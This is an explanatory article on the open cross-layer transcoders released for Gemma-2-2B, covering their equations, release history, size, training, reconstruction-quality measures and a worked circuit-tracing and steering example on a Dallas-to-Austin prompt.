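# The open cross-layer transcoders for Gemma-2-2B

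## What a cross-layer transcoder is and what was released for Gemma-2-2B

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is a network trained to imitate part of the computation inside a language model, using units that a person might be able to understand one at a time. In August 2025, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, working in a fellowship program at the AI company Anthropic, released two CLTs for Gemma-2-2B, a small language model whose weights Google lets anyone download. One has about 426,000 units and the other about 2.5 million. Anthropic had introduced the technique that spring on its own models, whose internals outsiders cannot access. The Gemma CLTs let outsiders run a close version of the technique.

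### From neurons to features

Gemma-2-2B is a transformer with 26 layers. For each input token (a word or a piece of one), it keeps a vector of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer reads from this vector and adds to it in two steps. Attention moves information between token positions, and then the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a feed-forward network with many neurons, processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

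Studying an MLP by looking at what each neuron responds to mostly doesn't work, because neurons tend to be polysemantic, meaning that a single neuron fires for many unrelated concepts. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the Anthropic paper behind the method, gives the usual explanation, superposition. A model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept across many neurons. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) adds that neurons are often non-zero, so it is hard to say when one is "firing" at all.

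The standard remedy is a sparse dictionary, a second network made of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns one of the model's vectors into a longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and the decoder turns the list back into a vector. Each entry in the list is a feature. Training pushes the decoder's output to match a target vector while allowing only a few features to be active at once. The list is often at least 32 times as long as the original vector, which leaves room for each feature to specialise in one recognisable concept.

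Training does not guarantee that a feature will do so. Somebody has to work out what it stands for afterwards, by running a large body of text through the model and looking at the passages where the feature fires most strongly and the next tokens it makes more or less likely. Hanna and colleagues show a feature that appears to fire at the ends of plural noun subjects. A label like this is an interpretation by a person or another language model, and Hanna and colleagues note that how best to evaluate such labels is still an open question.

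### What the dictionary reads and what it predicts

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) reads a vector at one place in the model and reconstructs it. This is useful for finding which concepts are present there, but much less useful for finding how the model computed them. An SAE feature just before an MLP can affect one just after it through the MLP's neurons, and the strength of this effect depends on what else is active.

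A per-layer transcoder (PLT) predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so it can replace the MLP. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders on models of 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least as good as SAEs on sparsity, faithfulness and human interpretability. Transcoders help with circuit analysis because their features bypass the MLP's nonlinear neurons. If one also holds the attention patterns and the model's normalization factors fixed on a given prompt, the direct effect of one feature on the input to a later feature can be calculated using only multiplication and addition.

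A CLT keeps the reading side of the PLT and changes the writing side. Each feature still reads at one layer, but it helps to predict the MLP output of that layer and of every later one, with a separate set of decoder weights for each. For a single token position:

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell} + b_{enc}^{\ell}\right)$$

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = b_{dec}^{\ell} + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{k \to \ell}\, a^{k}$$

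Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ just before the MLP. Each row of the encoder matrix $W_{enc}^{\ell}$ is the direction in $x^{\ell}$ that one feature responds to. The encoder bias $b_{enc}^{\ell}$ sets how strongly $x^{\ell}$ must match that direction for the feature to activate. The vector $a^{\ell}$ lists the activations of layer $\ell$'s features. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so none of these activations are negative and most are zero.

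In the lower equation, $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the prediction of the true MLP output $y^{\ell}$. Each column of the decoder matrix $W_{dec}^{k \to \ell}$ is what one feature of layer $k$ adds to the predicted MLP output of layer $\ell$ per unit of activation, and $b_{dec}^{\ell}$ is a constant added for every input. The sum runs over layers up to and including $\ell$. With only the $k = \ell$ term, the equation would describe a PLT.

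The extra terms require many more decoder parameters. In a 26-layer model, a feature at the first layer needs 26 decoder vectors and a feature at the last layer needs one. This makes 351 decoder matrices across all layers, compared with 26 for a full set of PLTs.

Published versions of the equations differ in details. Ameisen and colleagues leave out the biases and use JumpReLU, which sets an activation to zero unless it exceeds a positive threshold. Plain ReLU keeps any activation above zero. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), which presents a later open-source library for training CLTs, also uses JumpReLU but includes the biases. Hanna and colleagues report that the Gemma CLTs use plain ReLU, and Jacopin (2026), who ran them in separately written software for *Planning or Improvisation?*, describes them the same way. The different activation function is one reason to call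 the release a close version of Anthropic's method and not a copy.

### Three features or one

Having many decoders is useful because MLPs in several layers can respond to the same information in different ways. For example, suppose a three-layer model receives French input. The information that the input is French is in the residual stream from early on and stays there. All three MLPs respond to it differently: layer 1 adds a general marker for French, layer 2 raises the odds of French function words, and layer 3 adjusts word endings.

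A set of PLTs has no way to share anything between layers, so each one has to learn its own "this is French" feature. Leaving out biases and all other features, the predictions are

$$\hat{y}^{1} = a_1 d_1, \qquad \hat{y}^{2} = a_2 d_2, \qquad \hat{y}^{3} = a_3 d_3,$$

where $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ rise and fall together because they all detect the same thing. A CLT can manage with one feature that reads at layer 1 and has three decoder vectors:

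$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = a\, d_{1 \to \ell} \quad \text{for } \ell = 1, 2, 3.$$

In a graph of how the parts affect each other, the PLT version can have up to nine links, because a French word in the input can feed all three features, the earlier features feed the later ones, and all three feed the output. The CLT version has two links, from the word to the feature and from the feature to the output. On a real prompt with hundreds of active features, this difference determines whether anyone can read the graph. Draye and colleagues say such near-duplicate features are part of the reason circuits built from ordinary transcoders grow too large to analyse.

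This works only to the extent that the later activity can be predicted from the earlier activity. If attention at layer 2 brings in new information, such as that the French words are a quotation inside an English text, no feature that reads at layer 1 could have detected it, so the CLT needs a new feature at layer 2.

It also has a drawback that isn't apparent from the equations. Suppose layer 3 in the original model depends on what layer 2 wrote, which depended on layer 1. A single feature that writes to all three layers could still predict every MLP output perfectly while giving the wrong account of how the model produced them. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues more generally that because training rewards sparsity, it favours solutions that leave out middle-layer features, even where the original model takes two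 separate steps. A shorter path in a CLT's account of a model may therefore mean that the CLT has removed duplicates or that it has left out a real step, and good reconstruction alone is not enough to tell which.

### From a transcoder to a graph

The *replacement model* is the original model with each MLP's output replaced by the transcoder's reconstruction, while attention runs as usual. The reconstructions are imperfect, and their errors compound from layer to layer. In Anthropic's tests on an 18-layer model of its own, the replacement model built from the largest CLT predicted the same next token as the original on about half of a diverse set of prompts.

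An *error node* represents what the transcoder missed on a particular prompt, the difference $y^{\ell} - \hat{y}^{\ell}$ at one layer and one token position. Adding these differences back makes the outputs match those of the original model exactly. But an error node has no incoming links and no interpretation, so an explanation traced back to one stops there.

An *attribution graph* connects the input tokens, active features, error nodes and most likely next tokens for one prompt. Each link has a number that measures the direct effect of one node on another. The method takes the attention patterns as given, so the graph can show what information moved between two tokens but not why the model moved it.

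### The release

Anthropic published *Circuit Tracing* on 27 March 2025, with a companion paper that applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its commercial models. The CLTs had between 300,000 and 10 million features for the 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Haiku. Ameisen and colleagues shared the code for their graph viewer and guidance on how to build a CLT. Anthropic did not release the weights of the models or the CLTs, so outsiders could not rerun the experiments.

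On 29 May Anthropic released circuit-tracer, an open-source library that computes attribution graphs for open models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) credits the library to Hanna and Piotrowski, with Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey, two lead researchers on the March paper, as their mentors. Decode Research, the group behind the interpretability website Neuronpedia, built a web interface for making graphs without writing code. Johnny Lin led the Neuronpedia work, and Curt Tigges was the group's science lead.

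This first version did not use CLTs. Its Gemma graphs used PLTs that Google DeepMind had trained for Gemma Scope, a 2024 collection of sparse dictionaries for the Gemma 2 models. Lin (2025) reported in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* that Neuronpedia's users had generated almost 5,000 graphs by 13 June.

CLT support arrived with version 0.2.0 of the library, which Decode Research's *Releases* page dates to 5 August. The release notes give the same reason for using CLTs as the French example: one feature can represent a dependency across layers and so shorten the paths in a graph. They also introduce "lazy" loading, which keeps in memory only the decoder weights that a prompt uses, and recommend it for CLTs in particular. A day later, *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) announced the open CLTs for Gemma-2-2B and for Llama-3.2-1B,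 a small model from Meta. The same newsletter presented *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a joint post by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode Research, which described the pre-trained CLTs as a way to help other researchers get started.

The files sit on the model-sharing site Hugging Face under the account name mntss. The list of supported models on PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page, where Python users can install the library, gives these repositories for the two models:

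| Model | Type | Repository |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | CLT, 426K features | mntss/clt-gemma-2-2b-426k |
| Gemma-2-2B | CLT, 2.5M features | mntss/clt-gemma-2-2b-2.5M |
| Gemma-2-2B | PLTs from Gemma Scope | mntss/gemma-scope-transcoders |
| Llama-3.2-1B | CLT, 524K features | mntss/clt-llama-3.2-1b-524k |
| Llama-3.2-1B | PLTs | mntss/transcoder-Llama-3.2-1B |

"Circuit tracing on Gemma-2-2B" can involve either PLTs or CLTs, and a PLT result is easy to mistake for a CLT result, so readers have to check which kind a given graph used. In circuit-tracer, the shortcut "gemma" loads the Gemma Scope PLTs, while loading a CLT requires the name of its repository. A 2025 copy of Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracer* page also has the Gemma Scope PLTs selected for its example graph.

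The CLTs go by several names. Jacopin calls them the mntss CLTs. *Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026) uses the smaller one and cites it as the work of Piotrowski and Hanna. Neuronpedia hosts browsable pages for CLT features under the title "Circuit Tracer Transcoders". It lists about 98,000 features per layer, or roughly 2.5 million over 26 layers, so these pages must belong to the larger set.

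The Gemma CLTs have little documentation. Hanna and colleagues, who presented the library at a workshop in November 2025, list them among the available transcoders as "Two sets of ReLU CLTs with distinct feature dimension sizes" and say they trained the CLTs themselves. On Neuronpedia, the configuration entry for one of the layers, Hanna and Piotrowski's *8-CLT-HP*, reads "No Configuration Found".

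The library became an official Decode Research project in February 2026 and now supports a CLT for GPT-OSS, a 20-billion-parameter open model from OpenAI. Google has also published CLTs in Gemma Scope 2, the follow-up collection for its Gemma 3 models. Jacopin built experiments on the 2025 CLTs for Gemma-2-2B in 2026, as did Friedman and Song.

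## Size, training and reconstruction quality

### How large the two sets are

The smaller Gemma CLT has 16,384 features at each of the model's 26 layers, or 425,984 in total. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)* (Chen, He and Mesgarani, 2026) gives this count for the set it uses, mntss/clt-gemma-2-2b-426k. Neuronpedia lists the larger set as having "98k" features per layer. The exact number is probably 98,304, six times the smaller set's width, which would make 2,555,904 in total.

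The number of parameters follows from these counts and from the width of Gemma's residual stream, 2,304. Each set needs 26 encoder matrices and 351 decoder matrices, all of the same size:

$$(26 + 351) \times 16{,}384 \times 2{,}304 \approx 14.2 \text{ billion}$$

$$(26 + 351) \times 98{,}304 \times 2{,}304 \approx 85.4 \text{ billion}$$

Biases add fewer than three million parameters. Gemma-2-2B has about 2.6 billion parameters, so the transcoders are roughly 5 and 33 times its size. These figures are calculated, but anyone can check them by downloading the weights, which should take up about 28 GB and 171 GB at two bytes per parameter.

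The decoders hold 93% of the parameters, mostly because each feature needs a separate decoder for every later layer it writes to. Per-layer transcoders (PLTs) with the same number of features as the smaller set would need only about 2 billion parameters.

### What training optimises

Training minimises the sum of a reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell} \lVert y^{\ell} - \hat{y}^{\ell} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell} \sum_{i} P(a_i^{\ell})$$

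The first term sums the squared difference between the true and predicted MLP outputs over all layers. Because features write to later layers, the layers of a CLT have to be trained together, whereas PLTs can be trained one at a time. The second term applies a penalty $P$ to each feature's activation, and a larger $\lambda$ gives sparser activations but allows more error.

Ideally $P$ would be proportional to the number of active features. But that number doesn't change when the weights move slightly, so it provides no useful gradient for training. The traditional substitute, the L1 penalty, is proportional to the activation, so it also shrinks the activations of features that should be strongly active.

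The penalty that Ameisen and colleagues used at Anthropic comes closer to a flat fee:

$$P(a_i^{\ell}) = \tanh\left(c \, \lVert W_{dec,i}^{\ell} \rVert \, a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

Here $c$ is a constant and $\lVert W_{dec,i}^{\ell} \rVert$ is the length of the single vector formed by joining all the feature's decoder vectors. The tanh function rises steeply near zero and then levels off. Raising its input from 0 to 1 increases its output by 0.76, while raising it from 1 to 3 adds only another 0.23. Multiplying by the decoder length prevents the network from lowering the penalty by shrinking every activation and enlarging the decoders to compensate.

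Anthropic combined this penalty with JumpReLU, which sets inputs below a threshold to zero and leaves those above it unchanged. With a threshold of 0.5, an input of 0.4 becomes 0, while 0.6 and 1.2 stay the same. Plain ReLU can only get the same cutoff by subtracting 0.5 from every input, which turns 0.6 into 0.1 and 1.2 into 0.7, so the larger value goes from twice the smaller to seven times it. Anthropic also used a pre-activation loss, which pushes inactive features slightly towards firing, because a feature that never fires would otherwise receive no training signal.

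The Gemma CLTs use a plain ReLU, but the penalty used with it is undocumented. In an August 2025 report whose authors include Hanna and Piotrowski, Lindsey and colleagues paired ReLU with the tanh penalty in their own experiments, so tanh is a reasonable guess for the Gemma CLTs.

Hanna and colleagues also do not give the training text, the number of tokens, the average number of active features or the reconstruction error for either set of transcoders. Lindsey and colleagues do not provide this information either, since their measurements are on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B.

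### Lessons from training CLTs

Piotrowski and four other researchers wrote the part of that August report on training transcoders. Their advice shows what such a project involves, but it comes from CLT work in general and may not describe how the Gemma release was trained.

Dead features, which never activate on any input, were a recurring problem. The sparsity coefficient, the constant inside the tanh and the learning rate interact, and a bad combination can leave a large part of the dictionary dead. The pre-activation loss helps, but it can also make the results look better than they are by keeping useless features alive. The researchers recommend tracking each layer separately and following a running average of how often each feature fires, which gives earlier warning than recording when it last fired.

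Memory was the main constraint. Adam, the usual training algorithm, keeps two running averages for every parameter. The researchers could store the parameters in 16 bits, but training generally became unstable unless Adam's averages stayed in 32 bits. At the parameter counts above, those averages alone would take about 114 GB for the smaller Gemma CLT and 683 GB for the larger. The researchers had some success dropping one of the two averages, which halves this memory. In some cases, they could also store the averages in 8 bits.

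Storing the training data is also difficult. A CLT learns from the inputs and outputs of every MLP. For a billion tokens, these take up more than 130 TB for Llama-3.2-1B and, by the same calculation, about 240 TB for Gemma-2-2B. Groups usually shuffle the tokens so that each batch mixes many documents. This is awkward at such a scale, so most keep a rolling buffer of a million or more tokens and refill it as it empties. Leaving out shuffling altogether made training less stable but had little effect on the final quality.

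A large CLT also has to be split, or sharded, across several GPUs. Usually, each GPU holds a share of the features and computes a partial reconstruction, and the GPUs then add these together. Another way is to split the decoders by output dimension, so the GPUs only need to exchange the few active features and their values. This reduces communication, and it works best with software that skips inactive features, since the decoders account for most of the computation.

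### How to measure quality

There are four common measures, and they can disagree.

Normalized error is the share of variation in the MLP outputs that the transcoder fails to reproduce. For one layer,

$$\mathrm{error}^{\ell} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y^{\ell} - \hat{y}^{\ell} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y^{\ell} - \bar{y}^{\ell} \rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{y}^{\ell}$ is the average output. A value of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and always predicting the average would score 1. L0 is the average number of active features per token. Error figures mean little without it, because allowing more active features almost always lowers the error.

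KL divergence compares the next-token probabilities of the original model, $p$, with those of the replacement model, $q$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q) = \sum_{v} p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The KL is zero when the original and replacement models give every token $v$ the same probability. If the original model were certain of one token and the replacement model gave that token a probability of 86%, the KL would be 0.15 with natural logarithms. At 44%, it would be 0.82.

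The replacement score measures the attribution graph itself. It is the share of influence on the predicted token that traces back to input tokens rather than error nodes. The calculation uses the size of every link, ignoring its sign, and rescales the links into each node so that they sum to one. It then traces influence backwards from the predicted token through all paths, each of which ends at either an input token or an error node.

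Suppose the output gets 60% of its input from feature A, 30% from feature B and 10% from an error node. Feature A gets half its input from the prompt and half from an earlier error node, while feature B gets all of its input from the prompt. The replacement score is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.6. A related measure, the completeness score, is the share of each node's immediate input that doesn't come from error nodes, averaged over nodes and weighted by their influence. Here it is 0.79. Completeness is less strict because an error early in a path doesn't count against every later step.

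A low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee a good graph. Squared error weights all directions in the output equally, but later layers may depend heavily on some directions and ignore others. Lindsey and colleagues found an example in skip transcoders, which are PLTs with an added linear route from the MLP's input to its output. These had lower reconstruction error than ordinary PLTs at the same sparsity, but on GPT-2 their replacement scores were generally no better. The researchers suspect that the linear route also carries forward the errors of earlier layers.

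Matching the model's predictions more closely doesn't guarantee a higher replacement score either. In another experiment, the same researchers fine-tuned skip transcoders on GPT-2 to reduce KL divergence, which fell from 0.33 to 0.20. Normalized error hardly changed, but the replacement score dropped from 0.723 to 0.705. Draye and colleagues tried optimising the replacement score directly, but training was unstable and noisy.

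### CLTs against PLTs

Lindsey and colleagues' comparison on GPT-2 is the best evidence that CLTs are worth their size. They trained each kind of transcoder on 100 million tokens and measured replacement scores on 260 prompts. To keep the total number of parameters about equal, they gave the PLTs 131,072 features per layer and the CLTs 32,768.

CLTs generally outperformed PLTs at the sparsity levels that matter for readable graphs (a few hundred active features per token or fewer), though the researchers didn't consider the gap dramatic. Among the CLTs, JumpReLU did best and ReLU was close behind. On Llama-3.2-1B, CLTs again beat PLTs, and the activation functions performed about the same. Using plain ReLU for Gemma therefore probably reduced performance only slightly, provided the tuning was good.

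The researchers also tested incremental CLTs as a way to get the benefit of full CLTs with fewer resources. In an incremental CLT, all features that write to a given layer share decoder weights. Incremental CLTs did about as well as PLTs of equal size, and matched full CLTs only with an added skip connection.

Users normally prune a graph before reading it. The researchers found that to get a small graph, training a less sparse transcoder and pruning the graph worked better than training an extremely sparse transcoder. They suggest aiming for 5 to 10 times as many active features as the final graph should contain.

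The comparison did not include Gemma-2-2B. Even a direct comparison of the Gemma Scope PLTs and the Gemma CLTs would not isolate the effect of the cross-layer connections, because the two also differ in activation function and size.

### Measurements on the smaller Gemma CLT

Chen and colleagues report numbers for the Gemma release, although they were testing a method for choosing features, not the transcoder. Their main task was indirect object identification, in which the model should, for example, complete "Then, Arthur and Ruby had a long argument, and afterwards Ruby said to" with "Arthur". They generated 2,000 such prompts and measured how much of the model's behaviour remains when the replacement model keeps only $K$ feature occurrences per prompt. A feature occurrence is one feature active at one token position.

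To rank the occurrences, they compared each prompt with an altered version and computed

$$S(f,t) = \sum_{s} \left(\Delta a_f(t)\, W_f^{(s)}\right)^{\top} \nabla_{h_s(t)} m$$

where $\Delta a_f(t)$ is the change in feature $f$'s activation at position $t$, and $W_f^{(s)}$ is what the feature writes at a later site $s$. The gradient $\nabla_{h_s(t)} m$ estimates how much a small change at that site would affect the output measure $m$. The best version of the method, FAP-Synergy, then reconsiders features near the cutoff and favours those that have more effect in combination with features already chosen.

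Chen and colleagues report KL divergence from the original model and faithfulness, the share of the model's preference for the right answer that the kept features recover. Faithfulness is 0 for the altered prompt and 1 for the full model. The last column shows KL divergence when they simply kept the most strongly active features.

| K | KL, FAP-Synergy | Faithfulness, FAP-Synergy (± standard deviation) | KL, most active features |
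|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.82 | 0.34 ± 0.40 | 1.29 |
| 100 | 0.73 | 0.40 ± 0.44 | 1.25 |
| 200 | 0.52 | 0.55 ± 0.46 | 1.18 |
| 400 | 0.30 | 0.74 ± 0.51 | 0.97 |
| 800 | 0.15 | 0.90 ± 0.52 | 0.70 |

With 800 of a prompt's about 5,190 active occurrences, or roughly 15%, the pruned model recovers most of the behaviour on average. That is encouraging for the smaller CLT, but 800 is far more than a person can read, and with 50 or 100 the pruned model loses most of its preference for the right name.

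Faithfulness also varies widely across prompts. Its standard deviation is 0.52 around a mean of 0.90, so the kept features recover much less than the full effect on many prompts and overshoot it on others. The Llama CLT had a lower mean at $K = 800$, 0.76, but a standard deviation of only 0.16. Part of the difference could come from how faithfulness is calculated. It divides by the gap between the full model and the altered prompt, so prompts where this gap is small produce extreme values.

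A second task, completing the documentation of Python functions, provides weaker evidence at small $K$. With 50 occurrences, every selection method scored between 0.40 and 0.43 on KL, including simply keeping the most active features. With 800, FAP-Synergy reached 0.12.

The count of 5,190 also allows a rough estimate of the missing L0. The example sentence above has about 15 tokens, which would mean around 350 active features per token, or 13 per layer. The true average could be quite different, because prompts vary in length and this is one narrow kind of text. Still, the estimate falls within the "hundreds" that Lindsey and colleagues consider useful for circuit tracing.

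When Chen and colleagues switched features off one at a time, only about 185 feature occurrences per Gemma prompt had a measurable effect. They attribute this to redundancy, with other features compensating for the missing one. If they are right, the CLTs still contain some of the duplication that sharing features across layers is supposed to remove.

They also had one language model describe the features they kept and another test the descriptions. On the name task at $K = 50$, the Gemma features scored 0.77 for clarity, which measures whether text written from the description activates the feature more than other text does. Chen and colleagues take their results as support for the idea that features relevant to a task are easier to interpret than features in general. But their tables can't establish this, because they compare only different ways of choosing relevant features and include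 no random sample from the dictionary. Describing and testing every feature in the smaller set would cost about $10,000, at the researchers' estimate of 2.35 cents per feature.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that all these results depend on the CLT as well as the selection method. The results also concern only the 426K set.

### How newer CLTs are trained

Groups that have trained CLTs since August 2025 have mostly tried to control sparsity more directly and reduce the computing resources needed for training. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's CLTs for the two smallest Gemma 3 models (270 million and 1 billion parameters). These CLTs use JumpReLU with a penalty that grows with the square of the difference between the number of active features and a target of either 50 or 150. For the larger Gemma 3 models, Google trained single-layer transcoders and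 some other multi-layer tools, but no CLTs.

To save computation, McDougall and colleagues initialize the CLT with features from single-layer models they had already trained, rather than with random weights. Joining these features together produced many near-copies of the same concept at different layers. So they go through the layers in order, and each time they pick a feature, they rule out the later ones most similar to it. They start training with a loose sparsity target and tighten it over 50,000 steps.

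CLT-Forge, a library from Draye and colleagues, makes training a CLT feasible for an academic group. They trained one for Llama-3.2-1B, with 65,536 features per layer, on 300 million tokens in 17 hours, using one machine with eight H100 GPUs. Compression reduced the stored activations from about 20 TB to 4 TB, though converting them to 8-bit numbers introduces a 12.5% error. They report that their CLTs for GPT-2 and Llama explain 70 to 80% of the variance, with replacement scores around 0.8 and completeness around 0.95.

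Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, drop the sparsity penalty. Their method keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each token and sets the rest to zero. It pools all layers before choosing, so layers that are harder to reconstruct can take a larger share. They trained several CLTs on Qwen3-8B-Base, a 36-layer model, with 32,768 features per layer and 3.2 billion tokens each:

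| Method of Zhuo and colleagues | Active features per token | Normalized error | Dead features | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 41.2% | 0.589 |
| TopK within each layer | 360 | 27.6% | 3.0% | 0.577 |
| TopK across layers | 360 | 27.1% | 3.2% | 0.617 |

Choosing active features across layers, instead of layer by layer, moved them towards the middle of the model. Layer 16 received about 14 per token and the last layer fewer than one. JumpReLU has the worst reconstruction error in the table but a better replacement score than layer-by-layer TopK, which is another case where lower error did not mean a better graph. Zhuo and colleagues attribute JumpReLU's better score to its larger number of active features.

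JumpReLU's poor results conflict with Lindsey and colleagues' finding that it worked best for CLTs. Zhuo and colleagues used the squared penalty from Gemma Scope 2 instead of Anthropic's tanh penalty. Their JumpReLU run left 41% of features dead, so it may have been badly tuned, and they describe JumpReLU as sensitive to the penalty coefficient.

Zhuo and colleagues also found that doubling a CLT's dictionary, with the number of active features fixed, reduced normalized error by about 11%. If the same rate held for Gemma-2-2B, the larger CLT, with six times as many features, would have about a quarter less error than the smaller one. This is a long extrapolation from a different model and training method, and it assumes that both Gemma CLTs have the same number of active features per token.

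## Tracing a circuit: the Dallas example

To complete "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model can identify the state as Texas and then retrieve its capital, Austin, or it could use a learned direct association between Dallas and Austin. Both produce the same output, so distinguishing them requires examining the model's internal computation. Anthropic's companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku found Texas features between the city and the answer, and Hanna and colleagues repeated the experiment on Gemma-2-2B.

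### Loading the model and choosing targets

circuit-tracer loads Gemma and a set of transcoders together, as one object called a ReplacementModel. With lazy loading, a CLT's decoders stay on disk and the library fetches only the vectors it needs. Suppose 4,000 features are active on a prompt, spread evenly over the layers. Their decoder vectors take up about 250 MB, while the full decoders of the 2.5M set take up about 159 GB.

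The library runs Gemma once on the prompt and records the active features, the MLP outputs, the attention patterns and the normalization factors. It then selects the next tokens to explain, by default the ten most likely, or fewer if a smaller number already covers 95% of the probability. Hanna and colleagues report that in their Dallas experiment, Austin has 44.1% of the probability and the next four tokens together have 20.7%. With this distribution, the top ten tokens can't reach 95%, so all ten become targets.

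Since version 0.4.0, released in February 2026, users of Hanna and colleagues' library can also choose their own targets. One option is the difference between two tokens' scores, which helps explain, for example, why Gemma scores "Austin" higher than "Fort" (presumably the start of "Fort Worth").

### Computing direct effects

Freezing the attention patterns and normalization factors at their recorded values makes everything between two features linear, because attention then moves vectors between tokens with fixed weights and normalization multiplies by constants.

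Ameisen and colleagues give the direct effect of a source feature $s$ on a target feature $t$ as

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell=\ell_s}^{\ell_t-1} \left(W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{\top} J_{\ell}\, W_{enc,t}^{\ell_t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of the source, which reads at layer $\ell_s$, and the target reads at layer $\ell_t$. The vector $W_{enc,t}^{\ell_t}$ is the direction the target responds to. The matrix $J_{\ell}$ carries this direction back to layer $\ell$ and to the source's token, through the residual stream and the frozen attention only. The sum covers every layer the source writes to before the target reads, and it stops at $\ell_t - 1$ because the MLP at layer $\ell_t$ writes after the target reads.

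For example, suppose a source at layer 2 and a target at layer 5 are on the same token, in a model whose vectors have two entries. If we ignore attention and normalization, $J_{\ell}$ leaves vectors unchanged. Let the target's encoder vector be (1, 0.5).

| Layer the source writes to | Decoder vector | Dot product with (1, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | (0.4, 0.2) | 0.5 |
| 3 | (0.1, 0.4) | 0.3 |
| 4 | (−0.2, 0.2) | −0.1 |

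The dot products sum to 0.7. If the source's activation is 4, the edge weight is 4 × 0.7 = 2.8. A PLT feature with the same layer-2 decoder would have an edge weight of 2.0, since it writes to only one layer.

All the edges into the target, plus constant bias terms, sum to the target's exact value before the ReLU. If one feature contributes 2.8, other features 0.9, an error node −0.4 and the biases −0.3, the total is 3.0. Edges into a next-token target are computed the same way, except that the direction that raises that token's score replaces the encoder vector.

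The library runs one backward pass per target, because calculating every pair separately would be slow. The pass carries the target's direction back through the model, and the library can then compare it with the decoders of every earlier feature. The number of active features grows with the length of the prompt, so the library guide by Hanna and colleagues lists a default limit of 7,500 feature nodes.

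These effects are exact only for the frozen computation. In the real model, a large change to one feature could also alter attention patterns or switch other features on or off, which is one reason to test the result by steering.

### Pruning, labelling and grouping

The full graph is too large to read. The library ranks nodes by their influence on the targets over all paths, using the same calculation as the replacement score, and by default keeps the top nodes that together account for 80% of the total influence. It then prunes the edges in a similar way, with a default threshold of 98%. In Anthropic's work, pruning typically cut the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and reduced the behaviour explained by 20%. The pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

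The next step is to label the remaining features from their top-activating texts and the tokens they promote. Features in early layers often respond to particular words, and features in late layers often promote particular words. Features in the middle layers tend to be harder to label.

A feature's activity on one prompt can be misleading. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2025) conclude that feature 74108 at layer 20 of the larger Gemma CLT promotes "capital" as the next word. On the Dallas prompt, it fires weakly on "is", so it looks like a feature for that word. On related prompts, it also fires on "as" and "the", and most strongly just before the word "capital".

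People then group features with similar roles into supernodes. The features only need to be similar in ways that matter for the prompt. For instance, Ameisen and colleagues grouped three different features for the word "digital" because the word mattered only for its first letter, which was used in an acronym. Grouping also matters for steering, because a model usually represents a concept with several features. When Friedman and Song changed single features of the smaller Gemma CLT, the answer rarely changed much.

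All this takes time. Birardi and Paulo cite an estimate of about two hours per prompt for an experienced person.

### Replacing Texas with California

Hanna and colleagues say they traced the Dallas prompt with the 2.5M CLT and found a group of Texas features. They then traced the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a group of California features. To test whether these features determine the answer, they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and amplified the California ones.

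They used constrained patching, which changes the MLP outputs over a chosen range of layers:

$$y^{\ell}_{new} = y^{\ell} + \sum_{s} (a'_s - a_s)\, W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}$$

Here $a_s$ is a feature's original activation and $a'_s$ is its new value. Within the range, the MLPs don't recompute their outputs in response to the change, which avoids counting an effect twice. If they did, a feature's output at layer 16 could alter the layer-17 MLP's output, on top of the change that the feature's layer-17 decoder already makes.

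Hanna and colleagues chose layers 16 to 21 as the range because it was late enough for all the steered features to have an effect. They multiplied the Texas features at the Dallas token by −4 and set the California features to 10 times their original value. That value presumably came from the Oakland prompt, since multiplying an inactive feature by 10 would do nothing.

| Next token | Probability before | Probability after |
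|---|---|---|
| Austin | 0.441 | 0.087 |
| Sacramento | not in top five | 0.303 |
| San | not in top five | 0.112 |
| not | 0.077 | 0.077 |
| the | 0.053 | 0.041 |
| Texas | 0.041 | not in top five |
| Fort | 0.036 | not in top five |

The new top answer, Sacramento, is good evidence that these features carry information about the state and that later layers use it to pick a capital. An intervention that merely disrupted the model would not be expected to produce Sacramento in particular.

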